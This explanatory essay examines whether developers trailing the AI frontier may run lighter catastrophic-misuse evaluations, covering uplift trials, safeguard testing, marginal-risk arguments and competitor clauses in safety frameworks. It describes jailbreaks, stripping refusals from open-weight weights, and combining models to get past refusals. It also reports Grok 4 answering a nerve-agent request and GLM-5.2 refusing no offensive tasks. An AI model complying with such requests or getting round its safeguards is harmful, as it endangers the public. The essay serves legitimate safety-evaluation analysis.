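# Whether catastrophic-misuse evaluations should scale with a developer's capability level

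## What misuse evaluations measure and who runs them

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. AI developers are most concerned about misuse involving biological and chemical weapons and large cyberattacks. Before releasing their strongest models, the leading companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can give substantial help with a specified kind of severe harm. The results inform decisions about what protections the model needs and whether to release it. Because these tests take time and money, and some developers' models are much weaker than others, the question arises of whether a developer with weaker models may test less.

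Suppose a developer plans to release its best model next month, and the model performs about as well as the leading models did six months ago. Must the developer test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon? Its managers might reason that anyone looking for such help would use the stronger models already on the market, but they might also notice that nobody has checked what their own model can do.

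The frontier is the capability level of the strongest models at a given time. The developer in this example is a follower, meaning that its best model is measurably weaker than the frontier, and its capability lag is six months. The form of release matters too. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use, tighten its filters or shut it down. If it instead publishes the trained parameters, known as weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. James Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can then neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use.

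### From threat scenario to release decision

Testing begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might attempt what and which obstacle a model might remove. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the obstacle to a gate at the top of a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs (staff, equipment, materials and money), while a novice has few. A model may supply some of the missing rungs, such as instructions or help with failed experiments, but it cannot supply a laboratory. The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on who uses it.

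For biological weapons, many developers focus on misuse by people with modest training. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert". The policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Some of the twelve policies that Zhang compared describe no attacker at all, which makes it hard to say what a test should simulate. An Amazon team gave an exact description in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They defined the non-expert in biology as someone with at least one completed college-level course in a field such as microbiology but no completed degree in the life sciences, and they counted only scenarios aimed at 100 casualties or more. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

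The developer then chooses tests that fit the scenario and tries to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Testers may reword their prompts, give the model tools such as web search, or train it further on relevant material, and these choices can change the result considerably. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests, describes scores as typically a lower bound on capability, because a motivated user with time may get more out of a model than a standard test run does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that testers match their effort to what realistic attackers could achieve and add a safety margin, since people often find better ways to use a model in the months after its release.

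Evaluators compare results against a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards include refusal training (which makes a model decline harmful requests), classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

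Developers set out such thresholds in safety frameworks, their published policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to the results. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must apply specified protections, but crossing it does not necessarily prevent a release. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical cyber level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before the release.

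### Question sets, expert red-teaming and human trials

The cheapest tests are automated. A computer gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. LAB-Bench, a widely used set for biology research, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, on problems that come up in laboratory work. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the virology test cost about $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Running a finished set on a new model costs a fraction of that, and the Frontier Model Forum says a comparison based mostly on automated tests takes days.

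Automated tests are good for comparing models, and a poor score can help rule out a danger if the elicitation was thorough. A high score is harder to interpret. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but answering a question about a failed experiment is different from guiding a beginner through an experiment.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They question the model over many turns, follow up weak answers and judge whether its advice would work in practice. They can find dangers that no fixed set of questions would reveal, and the work mainly takes expert time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that assessments combining automated tests with expert review take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up. The results depend on which experts took part and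 what resources they had. Red-teaming can show that a model is able to give dangerous help, but it cannot by itself show how much better a typical novice would do with the model than without it.

That difference is called uplift, and measuring it requires a control group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates and nearly all new to laboratory work. One of the five tasks was growing human cells in a dish, an ordinary laboratory skill that is harmless in itself. A group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, while the control group of 76 had only the internet.

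Of those with a model, 68.8% succeeded in growing the cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The estimated uplift is 13.5 percentage points, or a success rate 1.25 times as high. This gap might be due to chance. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would still appear about 6% of the time, slightly above the 5% that researchers usually accept.

The trial mainly measured whether participants completed the three tasks at the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. With a model, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% without one, so there was no measurable uplift. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a small effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which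 is consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

Trials like this are slow and expensive. The laboratory work lasted eight weeks, the project cost $1.9 million, and according to METR it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR proposes running trials of this depth about twice a year, separately from any one release, and using them to check the automated tests that developers run on each model between trials.

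Smaller, cheaper studies replace laboratory work with tasks on paper or at a computer. Gupta and colleagues asked non-experts to write attack plans, which specialists graded without knowing who had used a model. Some participants had the model from the start. Others wrote a plan without it and revised that plan with its help on a second day, so the team could separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems at a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

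A fourfold gain on computer-based tasks is compatible with no clear gain in the laboratory, because a person may receive a correct protocol and still contaminate the cells. The laboratory trial is more relevant to scenarios in which a novice must produce something physical, though it tested models that are now more than a year old. Control groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants may use a chatbot after hours.

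### Testing with and without safeguards

A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score badly on a biology test, whatever it knows. Developers therefore test capability on a version with the safeguards removed or reduced (usually called pre-mitigation testing) and separately test how well the safeguards work (post-mitigation testing). Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses no request. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so they may have to make such a "helpful-only" version specially for the tests.

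Pre-mitigation testing estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Attackers may do this by using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse), stealing the weights, or retraining a model whose weights are public. Post-mitigation testing estimates what an attacker could do with the product as users receive it. Bowen and colleagues treat the post-mitigation estimate as a minimum because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

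Neither result alone is enough to decide whether to release a model. If a model has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses harmful requests, it may be acceptable to run it on a company's own servers with suitable restrictions, but in their view publishing its weights would clearly be unsafe. A model may also be acceptable if it answers every harmful request but knows nothing dangerous, although its developer will need better safeguards before building a stronger one.

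Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a model, include measurements of both what a model can do and how it behaves with safeguards in place. On a test of running online influence campaigns, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to operate autonomously, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. The two measurements can differ widely, as the cyber results in the joint card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 show. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks in use, because its classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8.

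### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of these tests themselves. Most frontier developers keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some also separate the testers from the executives who decide on release. Developers may hire outside help for the more demanding work. In one Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Two contractors supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven large developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, and listed no other human uplift trial. Amazon has since reported another.

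Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI has measured frontier models against human experts in biology and chemistry, and it tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. One Anthropic system card lists biological red-teaming with CAISI in its contents, and an earlier card also lists external testing by UK AISI. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model's capabilities.

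Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research make up a third group of testers, and they depend on developers for access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output, while "white-box" access also lets them examine the model's internal workings and train it further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

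Some developers already adjust their testing to a model's capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they typically skip the full assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks, unless a model has special abilities, as one trained mainly on biological sequences might. For other models, it may be enough to show that the new model scores consistently below one already judged safe. The Forum does not define "well below" numerically, so it is unclear whether a six-month lag would qualify. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Sonnet 5. Although the model is weaker than the company's best models, Anthropic assessed its chemical and biological weapons risks before release. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could give limited help to people otherwise unable to develop such weapons.

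## Four meanings of "capability level"

One developer might skip the full assessment for models well below the frontier, while another might look only at how much help a model could give an attacker, regardless of what rival models can do. Both can say that their testing scales with capability, but they may reach opposite decisions about the same model.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), one of the earliest official documents on the subject, contains this confusion. It calls capabilities "the key driver of risk" and says safety policies should follow them. But it defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and it says its process for matching safeguards to capability was not designed for other systems. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition when someone else releases a better one, even though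 its own capabilities haven't changed.

"Capability level" can refer to what a model can do, how far it trails the strongest models, how big its developer is, or what people will be able to do with it after release.

### What the amount of testing could depend on

Absolute capability is what the model can do, judged against a fixed standard such as a capability threshold. If a model can guide a beginner through a step that normally takes an expert, it can do so whether or not a rival has released a better one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common type of threshold in developers' biosafety policies, and as a better proxy for risk than training compute.

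Under this reading, the relevant measure is how close the model is to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a new model is far below the threshold, a modest rise in scores may not need in-depth assessment, because even a large measurement error would not put the model near it. Closer to the threshold, a small rise can matter. Testers may then check whether the model has a particular skill that attackers have so far needed but lacked and, if it does, run an uplift trial.

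One difficulty is that a developer must run some tests before it knows how much testing is required. Ball and Ramakrishnan add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

Distance from the frontier can be measured in months, benchmark points or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Part of its appeal is that it could keep the number of covered models low enough for a regulator with a small staff to look at each one closely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different compute limits would cover. In April 2025 about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 operations, and the median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165. With a limit that covered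 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado also favours a moving definition, because a fixed one will impose audits and reporting duties on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Maldonado also wants the definition to rest on capabilities relevant to that risk. These aims can conflict, since a model may remain dangerous long after other models have matched its capabilities.

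Some thresholds that sound absolute also change as other frontier models improve. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic at the time compared a model without safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Under Meta's wording, a rival's release could bring an unchanged model below the threshold.

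Developer size is easier to establish. Companies know their staff numbers and revenue and can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas test results come later. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a high compute threshold exempts smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models, for example any company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They want oversight of risks that no test of a single model can reveal, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets.

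But size is a poor guide to what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state working group, advises against using generic measures of a company because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build risky models. A headcount rule might miss OpenAI and Anthropic while covering a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The working group would use training compute only as an easy first filter. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is a less direct one. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become able to help many people build biological weapons.

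Finally, testing could depend on what users can do with the model after release, given its safeguards and whether the developer publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that developers of open-weight models should assess what a well-resourced group could get out of those models through further training. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability level than one kept on company servers. Ordinary users do not need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and republish the result.

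The framework, which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, also says that open-weight releases "well below the frontier" need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation. It therefore combines two readings of "capability level", which can give conflicting answers about a follower's model.

### What a developer might do less of

"Less testing" is also ambiguous. It could mean running no tests, putting less effort into elicitation, forgoing outside verification, or publishing less about the results.

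Skipping the tests entirely saves little if the alternative is an automated comparison that takes a few days. It also removes the evidence that would justify any other reduction.

Reducing elicitation is risky because attackers will not try less hard when the developer is small or its model is six months behind. Poor elicitation also lowers the score, so if a low score justifies light testing, a developer can qualify for light testing by putting too little effort into elicitation.

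Outside verification raises a separate problem of trust. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessors can add independence and expertise, but complement internal testing rather than replace it. *The California Report* warns that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them, citing earlier experience in New York. Outsiders can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model, but checking a claim about training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on an open-weight model, but only after its release.

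Publishing results is a comparatively small burden once the tests exist. *The California Report* notes that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. General findings are usually safe to publish, but details of specific weaknesses need more care, so a developer could reasonably publish a summary and give the sensitive parts only to a government.

These choices can depend on different measures. Every developer might run a cheap screen, while only those with models near a threshold would need outside verification. The case for using a developer's size is strongest in deciding who pays for the work. Few universities could afford a laboratory trial like the one described earlier, so a government institute might run or fund it, though the amount of testing would still depend on the model.

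### Five hard cases

The differences are easiest to see when a model's capability, its developer's size and its form of release do not go together. Below, "light" testing means a quick automated comparison with earlier models, and "full" testing means thorough elicitation, expert red-teaming and, where needed, a human trial.

Suppose first that a company with 20 employees trains a model on the outputs of a much stronger one (distillation). The new model trails the frontier by six months but scores close to a threshold for biological weapons, and the company offers it online with few filters. Maldonado notes that a distilled model can reproduce much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The classifiers that the larger model's developer runs on its own servers do not carry over. A compute rule must also specify whether to count the computation used to produce the training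 material, a question Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about artificially generated data.

In the second case, a large company that trails the frontier publishes its model's weights. The model scores low enough that light testing would suffice if it stayed on the company's servers. But with the weights public, its safety also depends on what others train it to do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The paper also found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, so publication alone does not determine how much testing a model needs.

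Suppose a leading laboratory releases a small, cheap model on its own servers, and the model is weaker in every relevant area than an older one that testers judged safe even without safeguards. Distance from the frontier is ambiguous here, because the model trails the frontier but its developer does not. The laboratory needs a comparison to show that the model is weaker, because it cannot assume this from the model's size. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Ball and Ramakrishnan also question whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than a single large one.

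The fourth case is a university team that trains a model on biological sequences and publishes the weights. The model cannot hold a conversation or write software, but it is unusually good at one task relevant to biological weapons. It would rank far behind the frontier on general benchmarks but might rank first among biology models. Compute is little help in comparing it with general models because, as CSET notes, compute tracks capability only among models of the same type. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that tests of single models can miss what an attacker could do by combining models with different strengths. For example, an attacker could pair the biology model with an assistant that is good at planning.

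Last, a small firm fine-tunes another company's open-weight model to answer customers' questions. The original developer has tested the model thoroughly and found it far from any threshold, and the firm's training data contain nothing about weapons, so full capability tests would mostly repeat earlier work. The firm should still check the safeguards because, according to Tse and colleagues, even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. They recommend retesting the affected parts after a material change to the training data, the model's tools or how it is released. If the firm had instead trained the model on laboratory protocols, it would need to test biological capability again.

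The table shows how much testing each reading would require under these assumptions.

| Case | Absolute capability | Distance from the frontier | Developer size | What users can do after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm trains on a stronger model's outputs | Full | Light | Light | Full |
| Large follower publishes weights | Light | Light | Full | Full |
| Leading laboratory releases a small, weak model | Light | Light for the model, full for the developer | Full | Light |
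| University releases a narrow biology model | Full, for biology | Light among general models, full among biology models | Light | Full, for biology |
| Small firm fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service | Light | Light | Light | Light for capability, full for safeguards |

The developer-size column matches the danger least well, because the distilled model and the biology model get light testing while the laboratory's weak model gets full testing. Absolute capability is a better match, but only if it means capability in the dangerous field rather than an average over many subjects. It must also be adjusted for how the model is released, as the case of the published weights shows.

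### Absolute capability without a discount for trailing

Absolute capability and distance from the frontier can differ, but they are easy to confuse because a weak model is usually also far from the frontier. Suppose that 100 on a made-up scale is the threshold for dangerous biological capability. An absolute rule requires full testing for models that score 90 or above, which leaves a margin for error, while a relative rule requires it for any model within 15 points of the best one.

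When the best model scores 80, the relative rule requires full testing of a model that scores 70, even though that model is far below the threshold. When the best model scores 130, the rule requires full testing only of models that score 115 or above, so a model at 110 gets light testing despite being past the threshold. A developer that always stays 20 points behind the best model never has to run a full test.

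Accepting lighter testing for models that can do little harm is therefore consistent with rejecting it for models that merely trail their rivals. Comparisons between models are still useful, but their value depends on the reference model. Scoring below a model already judged safe is reassuring, but scoring below GPT-6 Astra on cyber tasks is not, because Astra has crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold.

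Open-ended searches for new dangers should concentrate on the strongest models, because these may have abilities that nobody has seen before and for which no threshold exists. This does not justify doing less to check followers' models for dangers that testers already know how to look for.

To justify that reduction, a follower needs a further premise: that its model adds little danger once people can use a stronger one.

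## The argument that a weaker model adds little risk

The claim that a weaker model adds little risk depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk of harm involving a model, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to a stated baseline. If a chatbot explains how a pathogen spreads and a library book explains it equally well, an attacker gains nothing by asking the chatbot. The chatbot still contributes to absolute risk, but its marginal risk compared with the library is close to zero.

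The idea gained ground in AI policy during the debate over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much danger such models add to that of existing technology. They concluded that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not yet good enough to answer the question. Other industries had used the idea before. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief for the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give the example of European transport regulation, which requires new systems to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

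Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to calculate from past cases how often AI will contribute to one, but testers can compare two models or two groups of novices. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues made such a comparison, with internet access as the baseline.

How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. On the made-up scale from the previous section, where 100 is the threshold for dangerous biological capability, a new model might score 110. If the best model of 2023 scored 60, the new one adds 50 points to what was possible then. If the developer's previous model scored 105, the new one adds 5. If a rival's model scores 130,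 the new one seems to add nothing. A follower that wants to test less has to rely on the comparison with the rival.

### The argument and its best form

The argument has four steps:

1. What matters is the risk that a model adds, not all the harm in which it might play a part.
2. Anyone who wants to use AI to cause mass harm can already use a stronger model.
3. A follower's model therefore adds little risk.
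4. Testing the follower's model would therefore change little, so the developer may do less of it.

Zach Stein-Perlman makes the best case for the first three steps in an appendix to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He says that to prevent misuse of a model hosted on its own servers, a developer only has to make sure the model gives attackers no help beyond what they can get from open-weight models, models with weak safeguards and stolen models.

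The argument is stronger when it compares a new model with models that an attacker could use for harm, rather than with the most capable model in existence. Suppose an open-weight model scores 110 in biology and anyone can remove its refusals. A second company then offers a model that scores 105 on its own servers, with ordinary filters. An attacker who can run the open-weight model has no reason to try to get past those filters. Even if a full set of tests confirmed that the second model has dangerous knowledge, the attacker would already have a better source.

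Stein-Perlman gives other reasons for treating misuse of hosted models as a relatively small problem. He thinks misuse is less serious than some other risks from AI, and that developers largely know how to prevent it on their own servers. He also expects everyone to notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, which would give companies time to stop offering their models widely. This last reason assumes that attacks will grow gradually. That assumption is more plausible for cyberattacks, which happen constantly, than for biological weapons, where the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

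His remark does not support this argument for a developer that trails the frontier but publishes its weights, because its release adds to the models that everyone else compares theirs with.

### Whether attackers would use the stronger model

The second step of the argument assumes that attackers would turn to the stronger model if the follower's model were unavailable or refused to help. Williams and colleagues examine a closely related assumption. They imagine a developer that lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable competitor, and name three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same. They say there may be more.

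The argument holds only if attackers know that the competitor's riskier model exists and can help them, which Williams and colleagues call questionable. A terrorist who doesn't follow AI news might open the best-known chatbot, even if a less famous model would be more useful. If that chatbot begins to answer dangerous questions, the terrorist may learn that AI can help.

How likely this is depends on the type of attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and explained that users can remove its safety controls. Anyone who follows technology news could have learned about the model. Developers disclose less about which models help most with pathogens, so an attacker interested in biology may have less information to choose by.

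Switching to the riskier model must also be easy. Williams and colleagues call this condition questionable too, although they think switching is probably easy in most cases. Moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model can be harder, because the user may need powerful hardware and some skill to set it up. These requirements would hardly hinder a state laboratory, but they might stop the novice whom developers' biological thresholds usually describe. A weaker model offered through a simple website could therefore increase the risk from novices even if a stronger open-weight model existed.

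Finally, the argument assumes that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold. They cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which shows how an attacker can divide a task between models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests will still solve difficult parts of the task that look innocent, and a weaker model without such refusals can do the parts that the strong one declines. A follower's model can therefore add risk even if it is worse than the strong model at everything.

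The GovAI researchers based these verdicts on their own judgement. They did not measure how attackers choose their tools, and their brief had no formal peer review. But the burden of proof falls on the follower, because it claims that its model changes almost nothing, which is true only if all three conditions hold for the attackers it is worried about.

The argument also applies only to misuse. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault puts more people at risk, even if a stronger model is already available.

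### Capability that an attacker can use

An attacker may get much less help from a model than its score on a capability test suggests. The attacker must have access to the model, get past any safeguards and know how to use its answers. A weaker model that complies with harmful requests may therefore be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses them.

On the earlier scale, where 100 marks dangerous capability, the leading model scores 130, but its classifiers and refusals limit a typical novice to help worth 80. A follower then publishes a model that scores 110 and refuses nothing. The novice can now get help worth 110, which crosses the threshold. Ranking the models by capability alone would miss this increase, because the new model is 20 points behind the leader. For a skilled attacker who can already get help worth 120 from the leading model, the new model adds nothing unless the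 attacker combines the two. The same release can therefore add a large marginal risk from one group and none from another.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it just a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (research with both beneficial and harmful applications). Someone with hostile intentions and no skill at jailbreaking could therefore find it more useful than either of the stronger models, a risk that a developer looking only at the capability results would miss.

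The result does not show that GLM-5.2 could complete an attack, because a model can agree to a task and still fail at it. It also doesn't measure what a persistent attacker could get out of Claude Opus 4.7. Refusals often fail against determined users, which would narrow the practical difference between the two models.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also evaluated GLM-5.2 and rated its cyber capability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. It found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with, which is a milder finding than SaferAI's of no refusals. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but noted that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

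Refusals vary widely across many models. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, testers gave 52 models from 10 major developers biology questions that a model should decline to answer for the general public. Results for the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points. The test also includes 144 harmless biology questions, some close to risky topics, to identify models that look safe only because they refuse too much. A ranking by capability would not measure these differences.

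A developer that is behind overall can still be competitive in a dangerous field. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working exploits, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

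Anthropic's classifiers pass cyber requests from Fable 5 to an older model. If Z.ai tested Fable 5 as ordinary users receive it, the score may reflect the classifiers more than what the model can do without them. That would make the comparison less useful for judging which company has the stronger technology, but an attacker who cannot get past the classifiers faces the same restriction.

The claim that attackers can already use a stronger model therefore needs to be more specific. It must show that, for each kind of attack, the people the developer is worried about can already get at least as much help from another model, given that model's current safeguards, and would gain nothing from also using the new one. This will sometimes be true. For example, a new hosted model that is worse than GLM-5.2 at biology and cyber tasks, and has better safeguards, probably adds little for anyone able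 to run GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is not far behind the best models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the recent lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. But the developer can make this comparison only if it knows how its own model performs in each field.

### The competitor clauses in developers' frameworks

Some leading developers have written a version of the argument into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the clauses as they stood that month.

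| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A developer that has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI | A developer whose system has High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires for that capability |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The recommended level of security |
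| Meta | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the critical risk threshold |
| Microsoft | Tools and information already available, including open-weight models | The capability level Microsoft assigns to the model |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a capability threshold |

The six clauses differ considerably. Amazon's gives internet search as an example and does not mention rival models, though Williams and colleagues think the wording might cover them. Meta's test for calling a model dangerous is the most demanding, because a model counts as critical only if the threat scenario would not happen without it. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each could conclude that its own was not essential because the other's was available.

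Anthropic broadened its clause over time. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer approached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger, to press the US government to act and, as the Frontier Model Forum reports, to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer. Anthropic replaced this version of its policy in February 2026.

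In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept its provision on security and a statement that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

OpenAI set the most explicit conditions for weakening its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed such a system, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

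All of this is hard to confirm. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's model is harder, because developers keep some of their safeguards confidential and their published scores may not be comparable.

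Grok 4 shows how misleading public documents can be. In August 2025, xAI reported that the model had strong biology and chemistry capabilities and said it had put safeguards in place. About a week later, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. By the time he published his critique, it no longer did. A rival that relied on xAI's description would have been wrong about the safeguards, and the results of its own quick test would have been out of date within days.

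### When every developer makes the same argument

Even if each developer judged its own marginal risk correctly, the combined result could be bad. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Suppose five developers protect their models at level 8 on a ten-point scale and a sixth drops to level 2. If the other five may lower their safeguards whenever a competitor is less careful, they can all drop to level 2 too.

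OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this but does not prevent it. The five could still drop to level 3, which would remove most of the protection, though they could not go lower unless the sixth did.

Risk can also rise in steps too small for anyone to object to, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If ten developers each raise the total risk by 1% a month, each starting from the level the last one left, the total rises by about 10% in the first month. After a year it is about 3.3 times its starting level, although no developer added more than 1% at a time. Followers can contribute by publishing weights, since each release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer assesses its model.

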